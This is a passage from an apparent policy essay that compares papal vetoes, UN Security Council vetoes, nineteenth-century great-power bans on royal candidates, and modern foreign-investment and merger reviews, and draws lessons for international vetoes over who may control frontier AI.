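Still, many of the cardinals may already have known about the veto during the first two ballots, so those ballots do not show how they would have voted without it. According to a newspaper report from August 1903, held by the National Library of New Zealand, the Austrian cardinals revealed their government's intention early in the conclave. A cardinal who heard this might have kept his vote from Rampolla on the first day. Rampolla's later collapse is also hard to interpret. According to Papers Past, he urged his supporters to switch to Sarto, and first six and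 eventually twenty did, which matches his fall from 30 votes to 24 and then to 10. He may have given up because of the veto or because he could see that he was not going to win.

A change in procedure also makes the question harder to answer. In earlier conclaves, cardinals could switch their votes to another candidate after an indecisive ballot. This step, called the *accesso*, usually helped the leader, but Oreglia dropped it in 1903 because he thought it too complicated. A memoir published twenty years later claimed that Rampolla would have won with the *accesso*, but offered no evidence. Mathieu thought it would have changed the voting, though nobody could say by how much.

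Rampolla would probably have lost anyway, and Austria's veto removed whatever chance he had of a late recovery. The veto therefore had less effect than its reputation suggests, though Austria would have struggled to predict this.

### How Pius X ended the veto

Pius X, the veto's chief beneficiary, abolished it within six months of his election. He had first asked a commission of cardinals to review the question. Eugenio Pacelli, a young Vatican official who later became Pope Pius XII, prepared the historical study and found no papal document that granted the right. The cardinals agreed that the old reason for tolerating the veto had disappeared along with the Papal States.

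On 20 January 1904, Pius X signed the constitution *Commissum nobis*, which banned state vetoes in papal elections. He wrote "we condemn" (*reprobamus*) rather than "we repeal" because he believed states had never had a right of veto. The ban covers anyone taking part in a conclave who accepts a government's commission to propose a veto, even as a simple wish. It also covers anyone who hears of such a veto and passes it on, in speech or writing, directly or through others. The penalty is automatic excommunication, which only the next pope can lift.

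Pius X set no penalty for the rulers themselves. Jamin explains that they had no part in the election, so the law had to deal with the cardinals who might carry their messages. The commission's minutes also show some political caution. One cardinal warned that condemning the sovereigns could have very serious consequences. Pius X kept the constitution unpublished until 1909, and the Vatican advised its ambassadors to give the text only to governments that asked for it.

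The ban held even when, according to Pieniężny, the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco tried in 1963 to block Giovanni Battista Montini through a friendly cardinal. The conclave elected Montini as Paul VI.

Pius X could end the veto without any government's consent because it had always depended on cardinals who were willing to deliver and obey it. A veto over frontier AI that rested only on custom would have the same weakness. It would stop working once a developer and its government felt strong enough to ignore the other states.

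### The Security Council's vetoes

Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council (Güldoğan 2026, *UN Security Council completes hearings for 3 secretary-general candidates*). A candidate needs at least nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States).

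The Council can select a candidate as well as block one, because it decides which name reaches the Assembly, whose 193 members can then approve or reject that person. A single permanent member can stop anyone, but to get its own candidate recommended it needs at least eight more votes and no veto from the other four. The three Catholic crowns were in a similar position. Their formal right was only to exclude, although they could also press friendly cardinals to vote for someone they liked.

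Before it votes formally, the Security Council tests candidates in secret, unofficial straw polls. Xinhua's *Security Council holds 8th straw poll on candidates for next UN chief* (2026) reports that members are believed to receive one ballot per candidate, which they can mark "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed". In some rounds the permanent members use ballots of a different colour, which shows that a candidate faces a possible veto but not which state is behind it. By contrast, a crown that excluded a cardinal had to have its representative announce this to the whole conclave.

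In 1981 China blocked Kurt Waldheim's bid for a third term, and the United States blocked his main rival, Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. The Security Council recommended Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru on 11 December, three weeks before the new term began, according to WPXI's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*.

In 1996 fourteen of the UN Security Council's fifteen members voted to give Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term as Secretary-General, but the United States vetoed him. The Council recommended Kofi Annan on 13 December. The United States preferred Annan, so by blocking Boutros-Ghali it came close to choosing his successor, although the other permanent members still had to accept Annan.

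The 2026 selection shows that unlimited refusals can prolong the process. The Council held its first straw poll on 30 July. By mid-October, none of the seven candidates had the support of all five permanent members, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). Two more candidates then joined the race. The Council held its tenth poll on 30 November, equalling the record set in 1996, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*.

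The Council does not publish the results, but they leaked. Enikos' *ΟΗΕ* (2026) gives the fullest version:

| Candidate | Permanent members against | All members against | All members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
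| Feridun Sinirlioğlu (Turkey) | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Olara Otunnu (Uganda) | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| María Fernanda Espinosa (Ecuador) | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Ivonne Baki (Ecuador) | 4 | 13 | 1 |

WPXI reports five votes against Rodrigues-Birkett instead of seven, but the two sources agree on how the permanent members voted. Grynspan was the only candidate with the nine votes needed for a recommendation, so only the vetoes blocked her. The other seven candidates would have fallen short even without the vetoes.

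The five permanent members cast 25 discouraging votes out of a possible 40 on the eight candidates. If each member could have vetoed only one candidate, as each Catholic crown could, at least three of the eight would have faced no veto.

A discouraging vote in a straw poll is weaker than a formal veto. It is anonymous, and a state loses nothing by casting it and can later change its mind. Between 20 and 30 November, the number of permanent members opposing Nusseibeh fell from three to one. Some of the 25 votes were probably bargaining positions or a way to tell weak candidates to withdraw. JNS's *Race for top UN job still murky in home stretch* reports that after the ninth poll the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, encouraged lower-scoring candidates to consider stepping aside so that the Council could look at a narrower field.

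By 4 December 2026, the Security Council had not recommended anyone to replace António Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December. Massoud (2026), in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*, notes that the Charter has no rule for a Council that fails to agree. Some diplomats expect a UN under-secretary-general to act as caretaker, and Waltz said the Council might need "contingency plans". The permanent members are therefore bargaining without knowing what happens if they fail to agree, which makes it hard to tell whom a delay would help.

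Earlier deadlocks ended in improvised solutions. In 1950 the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, but the General Assembly kept him in office for three more years without the Security Council's recommendation. After Dag Hammarskjöld died in 1961, the Soviet Union wanted a group of three to lead the UN. The Assembly appointed U Thant as "acting" Secretary-General for the rest of Hammarskjöld's term and later made him Secretary-General. A treaty on frontier AI that did not specify what happens in a deadlock would invite similar improvisation, and a developer already in control would be well placed to benefit.

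### Do vetoes favour inoffensive candidates?

Critics often complain that vetoes eliminate strong candidates and leave the ones nobody minds, because a candidate with a long record has had more chances to annoy a veto holder. The Catholic Encyclopedia objected that the right of exclusion barred "precisely the most capable candidates". People have made a similar point about the minor princes whom the European powers accepted as kings.

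The papacy offers some support. Jamin notes that the Catholic powers blocked each other's candidates with vetoes, so from 1523 the cardinals always chose an Italian rather than someone from one of the great Catholic nations. But for much of the first century after 1523, the formal veto did not yet exist, and rulers blocked candidates through factions of cardinals. Italians were also a majority of the electors, at least by 1903, when they made up 36 of the 62.

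Sarto fits the pattern less well than he first seems to. The newspaper report from August 1903 describes Germany as satisfied with his mild temperament and "politically colourless" convictions, and Austria as delighted. He looked harmless to the governments mainly because he had worked in parishes and dioceses instead of diplomacy. But Cantwell describes him as known for the severity of his theology, and Sarto soon outlawed the veto that Austria had just used.

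Cantwell also argues that Pius X was elected because electors tend to look for whatever the last leader lacked. After 25 years under the diplomatic Leo XIII, many cardinals wanted a pope with ordinary parish experience. In 1914, with the veto gone and a world war under way, they chose Benedict XV, a diplomat who had been Rampolla's closest collaborator. We would expect that result if the veto had been keeping diplomats out, but the war explains it at least as well.

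The evidence from the UN is also mixed. In the tenth poll of 2026, Grossi, whose work as head of the UN's nuclear agency has involved him in major conflicts, had more permanent members against him than any of the other three leading candidates. That fits the complaint, but the bottom four candidates each had four or five permanent members against them, so a lower profile is not enough to avoid a veto.

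Nusseibeh is the clearest counterexample, because she had the fewest permanent members against her even though human rights groups had criticised her more than any other candidate. They object to her because her country, the United Arab Emirates, is accused of arming and financing the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group implicated in war crimes. The UAE denies this. Grynspan had more support than Nusseibeh on the Council as a whole but faced two possible vetoes.

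A veto favours candidates who are inoffensive to the states that hold it, though everyone else may strongly object to them. If a few governments held a veto over who may control frontier AI, they would probably approve a developer that did not threaten them, even if it worried countries with no veto.

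## How the European powers barred candidates from thrones

Between 1713 and 1921, European governments repeatedly agreed to bar a particular prince or family from a throne. They wrote most of these bans into treaties, which the Catholic crowns never managed to do with their veto over popes. Several bans were class exclusions, which rule out a whole category of candidates in advance. Those for Greece, Belgium and Bulgaria excluded the great powers' own ruling families.

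### The Concert of Europe

Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia renewed their alliance against Napoleon on 20 November 1815. In Article 6 of the treaty, they promised to meet periodically and agree on measures to keep Europe peaceful. France joined them in 1818. Historians call their practice of making decisions jointly the Concert of Europe.

The Concert had no staff, court or voting rule. When a dispute arose, the powers' ambassadors usually met in one capital under the host's foreign minister and recorded their agreements in numbered protocols. An ambassador who disliked a proposal could refuse to sign or ask his government for instructions. In practice, decisions came close to requiring unanimity, although four of the five powers went ahead without France in 1840 in a dispute over Egypt. Smaller states attended only when invited, and often had no seat even when the powers were discussing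 their future.

Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimea within forty years of 1815, so Project Syndicate's *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era* is generous in crediting the Concert of Europe with preserving peace for half a century. The Concert's record on thrones is easier to judge, because each case had named candidates who either got the crown or did not.

### Two bans on a rival dynasty

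The best-known ban is a century older than the Concert. Charles II of Spain died childless in 1700 and left his empire to Philip of Anjou, a grandson of Louis XIV of France. Philip was also in line for the French throne, and Britain, Austria and the Dutch Republic went to war to prevent one family from controlling both countries. Britain accepted Philip as king of Spain at Utrecht in 1713, on condition that nobody ever held both crowns. Philip renounced his claim to France, two French dukes renounced theirs to Spain, and the treaty between Britain and France incorporated all three renunciations. Either government could protest a breach, but they had no judge to decide whether one had occurred.

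During the talks, the French foreign minister, Torcy, had warned the British that the renunciation might be worthless because, under French law, the next in line became king by divine right and could not give that right away. A series of deaths had left only one small boy, the future Louis XV, between Philip and the French throne. In 1718 Spain's ambassador in Paris joined a plot to make Philip regent of France.

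The regent, the Duke of Orléans, stood to inherit the French crown if the young Louis XV died and Philip's renunciation held. He therefore had a strong reason to enforce the treaty, and France joined Britain in a war against Spain. The danger that Philip would claim the French throne faded after Louis had a son in 1729. The ban held because Orléans, a powerful rival inside France, benefited from it, and because Louis survived a sickly childhood.

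Britain invoked Utrecht again in 1846, when a son of the French king married the Spanish queen's sister, who was then her heir. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, argued that the old renunciations would bar the couple's children from the Spanish throne. He could do little except protest, and the wedding went ahead. The queen later had children of her own, so nobody had to settle the question.

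The ban on the Bonapartes was stronger on paper. In Article 2 of their 1815 alliance, the four powers confirmed that Napoleon and his family were excluded forever from supreme power in France, and promised to enforce this with all their forces if necessary. In December 1848, French voters elected Napoleon's nephew Louis-Napoleon as president with about three-quarters of the vote. He seized full power in 1851 and became Emperor Napoleon III a year later. None of the four powers sent troops. Tsar Nicholas I of Russia showed his disapproval by addressing the new emperor as "friend" instead of "brother", the usual form between monarchs.

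By then, 37 years had passed since Waterloo. The revolutions of 1848 had badly shaken Austria and Prussia, and many conservative rulers preferred a Bonaparte to the French republicans he had suppressed. Enforcing the ban would have required invading a great power whose voters had just approved its ruler by a huge majority. A permanent ban on an AI developer could fail in the same way once the fear that led to it faded.

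### Powers that excluded their own princes

Greece began its revolt against the Ottoman Empire in 1821. Britain, France and Russia intervened under a treaty they signed on 6 July 1827. Each worried that one of the others would turn the new state into a dependency, so they barred all their own ruling families from its throne.

The protocol of 3 February 1830 made Greece independent, and its Article 3 required a hereditary prince from outside the families reigning in the states that had signed the 1827 treaty. Writers have dated this rule to 1829, 1830 or 1832, and the ministers who later had to apply it were no more consistent, but the French text in SigmaLive's *London Protocol* (2026) establishes the 1830 date. A protocol of March 1829 had contained a similar rule, but for a Greece that would still pay tribute to the sultan. The 1832 agreement gave the crown to a particular prince.

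This was a reciprocal class exclusion, in which each of the three powers gave up its own candidates in exchange for the other two doing the same. The rule was also fairly easy to monitor, since royal families were publicly known and it would have been hard to install a king in secret. Article 8 similarly restricted the use of force, barring each of the three from sending troops into Greece without the consent of the other two.

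The powers also chose the king themselves instead of leaving the choice to the Greeks. In a second protocol on the same day, they picked Leopold of Saxe-Coburg, a prince from a small German duchy, according to King's Collections' *The London Protocol of 3 February 1830*. Leopold was the widower of the British king's only daughter and lived in England on a British pension, but his family did not reign in any of the three countries, so the rule did not exclude him. He declined, and in 1832 the powers gave the throne to Otto, a teenage son of the king of Bavaria.

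Barring candidates from the Greek throne ended the competition for it among Britain, France and Russia, which then filled the vacancy together. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Convention relative to the sovereignty of Greece* lists those three powers and Bavaria as the parties to the agreement. No Greek government signed it. Archontology's *Greece* records that the Greek assembly recognised Otto three months later.

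The powers reused the idea for Belgium within a year. Belgium had broken away from the Netherlands in 1830, and its National Congress was about to elect a king while the five great powers discussed the country's future in London. On 1 February 1831, Palmerston reminded the other envoys that they had all promised to seek no exclusive influence in Belgium. He proposed that they refuse the Belgian crown if the Congress offered it to any prince of their ruling families, and he cited Greece as the precedent. The minutes, in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Protocole N° 14*, show that Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed at once. The French envoy, Talleyrand, asked to consult Paris.

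The protocol was secret. Two days later, the Congress elected the Duke of Nemours, a son of the French king Louis-Philippe, with exactly the number of votes he needed. On 7 February, Talleyrand informed the conference that the king would refuse on his son's behalf. Étienne de Gerlache, a Congress member, wrote that the news came like a thunderbolt, above all to those who had voted for Nemours because letters from Paris assured them that France would accept. When the British envoy in Brussels passed on the minutes, the Belgian diplomatic committee sent them back because it would accept messages about the choice of a head of state only from its own delegation in Paris.

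That did not change the outcome, because Louis-Philippe had held the French throne for just six months and could not risk a war with Britain over the Belgian one. In June the Belgian National Congress elected Leopold of Saxe-Coburg, who had earlier turned down the Greek throne.

The runner-up to Nemours had been Auguste, Duke of Leuchtenberg. France found him unacceptable because his father was Napoleon's stepson. He belonged to no reigning family, so the new rule did not cover him and the conference had to discuss him separately. Thirty years later, his nephew's candidacy in Greece caused a worse problem.

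### The Greek vote of 1862

Otto had no children, and under the constitution of 1844 his successor had to be Greek Orthodox. His younger brothers in Bavaria were next in line, but none converted, according to *Othon I, King of Greece (1832–1862)*. The exclusion rule faced its first real test when a revolt removed Otto in October 1862.

Much of the diplomatic correspondence survives in a House of Commons debate of March 1863, recorded in Hansard as *further correspondence moved for*. In early November 1862, Lord Russell, the British foreign secretary, reminded the Greeks that no member of the British, French or Russian royal families could become their king. The provisional government replied that this promise had lapsed with Otto's dynasty. The Greeks had an arguable case, since Article 3 of the protocol described the prince to whom the powers would entrust the new state but did not cover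 what should happen if his line fell.

Most Greeks wanted Prince Alfred, Queen Victoria's eighteen-year-old second son. One evening in November, about 2,000 people carried torches and his portrait to the British legation in Athens and cheered him as their future king.

Russia's own possible candidate was Nicholas, Duke of Leuchtenberg, the nephew of the man the Belgians had considered. His mother was a daughter of the late Tsar Nicholas I, and a special decree had made him a member of the imperial family. The Russian government accepted the exclusion rule but would not confirm that it covered him. One of its diplomats suggested that the rule might exclude the duke politically but not legally.

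Russia also insisted that the new king be Orthodox, as the Greek constitution required. Austen Henry Layard, who spoke for the Foreign Office in the Commons, pointed out that the only Orthodox princes available belonged to the Russian imperial house. If the family ban did not apply to the duke, the two rules together would leave him with almost no competition. Lord John Manners replied that a prince from elsewhere could convert or raise his heir as Orthodox. That was possible, but Layard's worry was also reasonable, because the religious requirement could have put a Russian prince on the throne even though it did not mention Russia.

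Russell responded by keeping Alfred's candidacy open. On 17 November he told his envoy in Athens not to interfere in the election. Layard later explained that if Britain withdrew Alfred first, the Greeks might elect Leuchtenberg, and Russia could then claim that he had been eligible all along. Russell wrote that a rule binding Alfred but not Leuchtenberg would put Britain in "a position of inferiority and inequality". On 4 December, three days after Greek voting began, Russia finally exchanged notes with Britain confirming that the ban covered Leuchtenberg.

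The MP Alexander Baillie Cochrane accused Russell of misleading the Greeks to win a diplomatic victory. The dates partly support his complaint. Russell warned the Greeks about the rule at the start, as his defenders said, but then let them campaign for a prince Britain did not intend to give them.

The votes, and what became of the main candidates, were as follows:

| Candidate | Votes, out of about 241,000 | What happened |
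|---|---|---|
| Prince Alfred of Britain | 230,016 | Barred by the 1830 rule; Queen Victoria also refused |
| Duke of Leuchtenberg | 2,400 | Barred once Russia accepted that the rule covered him |
| Ferdinand of Portugal | none listed | Proposed by Britain; declined |
| Ernest, Duke of Saxe-Coburg | none listed | Proposed by Britain; declined |
| Prince William of Denmark | 6 | Became King George I |

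Britain would almost certainly have refused to let Alfred take the Greek throne even without the treaty, because Victoria had decided that none of her sons would accept it. In the Queen's Speech of February 1863 (Hansard, *HL Deb 05 February 1863 vol 169 cc3-8*), the British government cited "Diplomatic Engagements" together with "other weighty Considerations". Russell had already described those considerations to his envoy. Alfred was second in line to the British throne, and his sons might one day inherit it after growing up in the Greek Church.

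The rule mattered more for Russia, because it gave Britain legal grounds to demand that Russia renounce Leuchtenberg. Alfred's popularity gave Russia a reason to agree. Leuchtenberg won few votes, but the effort to exclude him may still have been necessary, because Greeks who wanted a great power's protection might have turned to him once Alfred was no longer a candidate. The Russian foreign minister thought the British government believed this.

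The French foreign minister, Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, wrote that the three powers might be bound to one another by their exclusions without having the right to force them on the Greeks. That limit hardly weakened the rule, since each power could forbid its own princes to accept the throne. An AI treaty could work the same way if each government promised to stop its own developers. The other states would then need to monitor the governments, but would have no legal power over the companies. Nobody disputed who controlled Prince Alfred, but a developer with foreign investors and data centres in several countries would raise the Leuchtenberg problem again.

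### How the powers found George I

After refusing Alfred, Britain felt obliged to offer another candidate. Its special envoy, Henry Elliot, reached Athens on 23 December to propose Ferdinand of Portugal, the widower of that country's queen. He also brought a promise about the Ionian Islands, a mostly Greek-speaking group under British protection. Britain would support their union with Greece if the Greeks kept a constitutional monarchy, left their neighbours alone and chose a king to whom nobody had a "well-founded objection". The Greeks could still choose their own king, but they risked losing British support for the union if Britain disliked their choice.

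Ferdinand declined within a few weeks because he did not want to leave his sons. Britain then turned to Duke Ernest of Saxe-Coburg. On 5 February, Elliot told a Greek delegation that Ernest had accepted. Four days later, Palmerston, now prime minister, told the Commons that Ernest had declined. The parliament in Ernest's duchy would let him go only on impossible terms. William Gregory, an MP who supported the government on Alfred, still thought it reckless to offer the Greeks two kings without first checking that either wanted the throne.

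In the same debate, Richard Monckton Milnes objected that Britain was telling the Greeks they could choose any sovereign they pleased, while the ban limited them to "the princes of Germany". He thought the ban excluded the candidates with the best education and the broadest outlook, and he suggested that Greece might do better to govern itself for a while as a republic.

After the powers disqualified Alfred, Britain agreed to find a substitute, and the Greeks accepted Prince William of Denmark (Langenheim, 2023, *Greece Under the Glücksburg Dynasty*). A committee of British investors who held Greek bonds had recommended him in a letter that Baillie Cochrane read to the House. William was a Protestant and a naval officer, and he belonged to none of the three protecting powers' ruling families. He still had close ties to the British royal family, since his sister Alexandra married the Prince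 of Wales in March 1863. The Greek assembly elected William on 30 March 1863, and he reigned as George I for fifty years. Britain handed over the islands in 1864.

In about five months, the powers had gone from blocking candidates for the Greek throne to selecting them. Their treaty did not require this, and Britain might have left the Greeks to search alone. But Britain had lent Greece money and wanted a stable government there, and each refusal prolonged the time without a king. States that barred a developer from controlling a frontier AI system would face similar pressure to find a replacement if people depended on the system.

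### A prince whom nobody recognised

At the Congress of Berlin in 1878, the great powers created a self-governing Bulgaria within the Ottoman Empire. Article 3 of the Treaty of Berlin let the Bulgarian people elect their prince freely, but their choice needed the sultan's confirmation and the powers' assent. The article also barred members of the great powers' reigning dynasties from election. The powers could therefore reject a candidate even if he did not belong to one of those dynasties.

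Bulgaria's first prince, Alexander of Battenberg, was a nephew of the Russian tsar's wife. Like Leopold and William, he was a close relation who fell outside the category. Russia expected him to obey and turned against him when he did not. He abdicated in 1886 after pro-Russian officers kidnapped him. A Danish prince declined the vacant throne, and Bulgaria's leaders rejected a candidate Russia proposed.

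In July 1887, the Bulgarian assembly elected Ferdinand of Saxe-Coburg, an officer in the Austro-Hungarian army. Under the failed plan of 1863, Duke Ernest would have adopted one of Ferdinand's elder brothers as heir to the Greek throne. Ferdinand did not belong to the reigning dynasty of any great power, so the class exclusion did not apply to him. Russia opposed him anyway and persuaded the sultan to declare his position illegal. The other powers also withheld recognition, though less eagerly.

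Ferdinand stayed on the throne. Foreign representatives in Sofia continued to deal with his ministers, and Viennese bankers lent his government money. Only an invasion would have removed him, and Austria-Hungary, Britain and Italy did not want Russian troops in Bulgaria. Article 3 required the powers' approval but contained no procedure for dealing with a prince who took office without it, which favoured whoever already held the throne.

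Still, non-recognition hurt Ferdinand, who could not feel secure while Russia backed his enemies and who wanted his family accepted as a proper dynasty. In February 1896, he had his two-year-old son Boris, who had been baptised a Catholic, received into the Orthodox Church with the tsar as godfather. This infuriated the pope and Ferdinand's Catholic in-laws. Russia then dropped its objection, and the sultan and the other powers recognised Ferdinand within weeks, almost nine years after his election.

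Non-recognition did not remove Ferdinand, but it let Russia offer recognition in exchange for concessions. States that refused to recognize an AI developer would have similar leverage only if the developer wanted something from them, such as customers, chips or legal permission to operate. A government that kept a frontier system for its own military use might want nothing from them.

### One state's objection, and a war

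Spain's army deposed Queen Isabella II in 1868, and the new leaders spent nearly two years looking for a king. In June 1870, Prince Leopold of Hohenzollern-Sigmaringen accepted their offer. He came from the Catholic branch of the family that ruled Prussia. The branches had separated in the Middle Ages, but King William of Prussia was head of the whole house and had consented to Leopold's candidacy, which his chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, had secretly promoted.

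No treaty barred Leopold of Hohenzollern from the Spanish throne. The Greek rule applied only to Greece, and if the powers had adopted a similar one for Spain, they would have had to decide whether such a distant cousin of the Prussian king counted as a member of his royal family. France had no legal right to veto Leopold, but it refused to have Prussian relatives on both sides of it. On 6 July 1870, its foreign minister, the Duke of Gramont, publicly threatened war. Other governments, including Britain's, urged restraint, and on 12 July Leopold's father withdrew the candidacy on his son's behalf.

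Gramont then went further, instructing his ambassador to obtain William's promise never to consent to such a candidacy again. William politely declined at the spa town of Ems. Bismarck published a shortened account that made the exchange look like an insult, and France declared war on 19 July. France was defeated, and Napoleon III was deposed. That November, Spain elected an Italian duke as king, but he abdicated after little more than two years.

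The veto was only one cause of the war, since Bismarck was willing to fight and France feared Prussia's growing power in Germany. But the crisis shows the danger of a veto without agreed limits. A Catholic monarch who excluded a cardinal knew that the objection expired with the conclave. Gramont had no rule for how long his veto lasted or what he could demand in support of it, and he tried to settle both by ultimatum.

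### Hungary and the Habsburgs

The European powers' clearest attempt to bar someone from a throne without choosing the ruler themselves came after the First World War. Charles, the last Habsburg emperor of Austria and king of Hungary, withdrew from public affairs in November 1918 but never formally abdicated. Hungary soon restored its monarchy, and many Hungarians still regarded him as king.

On 2 February 1920, the main Allied powers declared through their ambassadors in Paris that they would neither recognise nor tolerate a Habsburg restoration in Hungary, which they considered a matter for other countries too. They said they did not intend to dictate Hungary's form of government or constitution, and the Hungarians could still have a republic or a non-Habsburg king.

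Charles tried twice in 1921 to retake the Hungarian throne. In March he appeared in Budapest and asked the regent, Admiral Miklós Horthy, to hand over power, but Horthy persuaded him to leave. In October he returned by aeroplane, gathered loyal troops and advanced on the capital by train, until government forces stopped him on its outskirts. Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, which had taken large territories from Hungary and feared that a Habsburg king would want them back, mobilised. A British gunboat took Charles down the Danube into exile. Under pressure from the Allies and Hungary's neighbours, the Hungarian parliament deposed the Habsburgs by law in November.

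The contrast with Napoleon III suggests that the success of such a ban depends largely on the strength of the country it targets. The powers had threatened force in both cases, but in 1852 they would have had to invade one of the strongest countries in Europe. Hungary in 1921 was small and defeated, a peace treaty limited its army to 35,000 men, and hostile neighbours were ready to march within days. A veto over American or Chinese developers would have to work against states much more like France in 1852 than Hungary in 1921.

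The Allies kept their promise not to name a ruler, but their refusal to accept Charles clearly benefited Horthy, who had once sworn loyalty to him. The Hungarians never agreed on another king, and Horthy governed the kingdom with its throne empty until 1944.

### Spare princes and unconsulted peoples

The powers could exclude so many candidates because Europe had plenty of others. Germany alone had dozens of small ruling houses whose younger sons had royal blood, suitable manners and no significant army. The Saxe-Coburgs were the most useful of these houses. They supplied rulers for Belgium and Bulgaria and three of the men whom the powers considered for Greece. Leopold, Ernest and both Ferdinands all came from the family, and Alfred was in line to inherit its duchy.

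Even minor candidates were in limited supply, because men with comfortable positions often refused a poor and unstable kingdom. Those who accepted were sometimes unsuited to it. Otto governed at first through Bavarian officials and then as an absolute monarch, until revolts forced a constitution on him and later drove him out. Frontier AI has no similar reserve of minor candidates, so if the American and Chinese governments each barred their own developers, as the powers had barred their own princes, no candidates would be left.

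The peoples who lived under these rulers had the least say in choosing them. The Greeks could not vote on the exclusion of 1830 or the appointment of 1832, and the powers set aside their near-unanimous vote of 1862. The Belgian Congress held a real election without knowing that four of the five powers had already ruled out the winner. Some peoples, such as the French in 1852 and the Bulgarians in 1887, did get the ruler they had chosen despite the powers' objections, because nobody was prepared to invade.

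## Existing powers to block a change of control, and what they miss

States already stop particular buyers from taking over technology companies, though each acts alone under its own law. Unlike the nineteenth-century powers, they seldom have to threaten force, because the buyer usually wants to keep doing business in the country that objects. But these laws mostly apply when somebody buys a company, and control of frontier AI can also pass by seizure, theft or succession.

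### Foreign-investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) brings together several government departments under the Treasury. It examines deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business, and some smaller investments in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data. A case usually goes as follows:

1. The buyer and seller notify the committee. Most do so voluntarily, but notice is compulsory for some deals involving critical technology or foreign governments.
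2. The committee has 45 days to review the deal and can take another 45 to investigate it.
3. It may negotiate conditions, such as keeping the new owner away from certain data.
4. If it still sees a threat to national security, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

The US president can prohibit a deal if there is credible evidence that the buyer might harm national security and if other laws offer no adequate remedy. Courts cannot review the president's findings. The steps in the review process add up to 105 days, although companies often withdraw and refile to gain time.

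Companies that skip the notice risk an order to sell later. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to give up the app's American business. The order was based on an acquisition ByteDance had made nearly three years earlier. ByteDance still owned the business in 2024, when Congress passed a separate law to force a sale.

A government can also trade its right to block a purchase for some control over the company. President Biden prohibited Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025. President Trump allowed it that June, after the companies gave the US government a "golden share" with the right to appoint a director and to veto certain plant closures.

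China's review works in a similar way, under rules in force since January 2021. Foreign investors must declare in advance any deal that would give them control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, including key technologies and important internet services. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, runs the review with the commerce ministry. Their joint office decides within 15 working days whether to review a deal. The general review takes up to 30 working days. If the deal may threaten national security, it then goes through a special review of 60 more working days, which the office can extend. The office can approve the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. If it prohibits a deal that has already closed, the investors must sell what they bought and restore the situation that existed before the deal.

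Both powers are vetoes in form, because neither government can use its review to pick the new owner. But each serves only the state that holds it. If a foreign company tried to buy OpenAI, the United States could block the sale, while other countries worried about the same buyer would have no part in the decision.

### How one competition authority can stop a worldwide deal

Merger control gives more countries a say. Companies that want to merge must notify the competition authority in every jurisdiction where their sales exceed a set level, and most jurisdictions bar them from completing the deal until the authority clears it. Each authority considers the effect on competition in its own market. If one refuses, the companies usually abandon the whole merger. They could in principle merge everywhere else, but they cannot split one set of chip designs or one team of engineers by country, and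 they don't want to lose the market that refused.

Qualcomm, an American chip designer, agreed in 2016 to buy NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, and eventually offered $44 billion. Eight of the nine authorities whose approval it needed cleared the deal, but China's never gave a decision. Chinese law lets companies go ahead if the authority misses its deadline, but Qualcomm withdrew and refiled its application in April 2018 at the authority's request, which restarted the review period. The companies' contract expired on 25 July, and Qualcomm abandoned the deal and paid NXP a $2 billion fee. Qualcomm could hardly have ignored China, where customers accounted for about two-thirds of its revenue.

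The United States and China were in a trade dispute at the time. That December, the White House said that President Xi was open to approving the deal if the companies proposed it again, which suggests that competition concerns had not been the main obstacle.

Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm from the Japanese group SoftBank met wider resistance. Arm, based in Britain, licenses chip designs to much of the industry, including Nvidia's competitors. After Nvidia announced the $40 billion deal in 2020, the British government looked into it, and the European Commission opened an in-depth investigation. Next INpact's *Rachat d'ARM par NVIDIA* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then told Nvidia it had concerns too. The FTC sued to stop the deal in December 2021, and the companies abandoned it in February 2022.

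No authority issued a final prohibition in either case. China stopped Qualcomm's deal by delaying its decision, although eight other authorities had approved it, while Nvidia faced overlapping objections from several authorities. Both deals collapsed before anyone had transferred technology, so there was nothing to undo. The existing owners kept control by default, and SoftBank later sold some of Arm's shares to the public instead of selling Arm to another chip company.

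An authority can also approve a merger with conditions and keep its influence for years. In 2020, China cleared Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on terms meant to protect Chinese firms. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken those terms, without specifying which ones. The possible penalties include fines and orders to sell assets (D'Agostino, 2025, *Nvidia Antitrust Violation Finding In China Signals Rising Global Enforcement Risks*). A state with a veto over frontier AI might prefer conditional approval to refusal, but it would then be helping to supervise the developer as well as deciding whether the developer was acceptable.

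The US Justice Department is asking about Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish open models. According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, officials want to know whether the deal would give Nvidia a fundamental distribution point for AI and a way to harm rivals. The inquiry may not lead to any action. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and says Hugging Face will continue to work with other chip and cloud companies.

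The department has also examined Nvidia's 2025 deal with Groq, a chip start-up. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its engineers without buying the company. A candidate could use the same method to acquire most of what makes a frontier developer valuable without changing its legal owner. A veto would therefore have to cover transfers of staff and technology as well as shares.

### The Manus case

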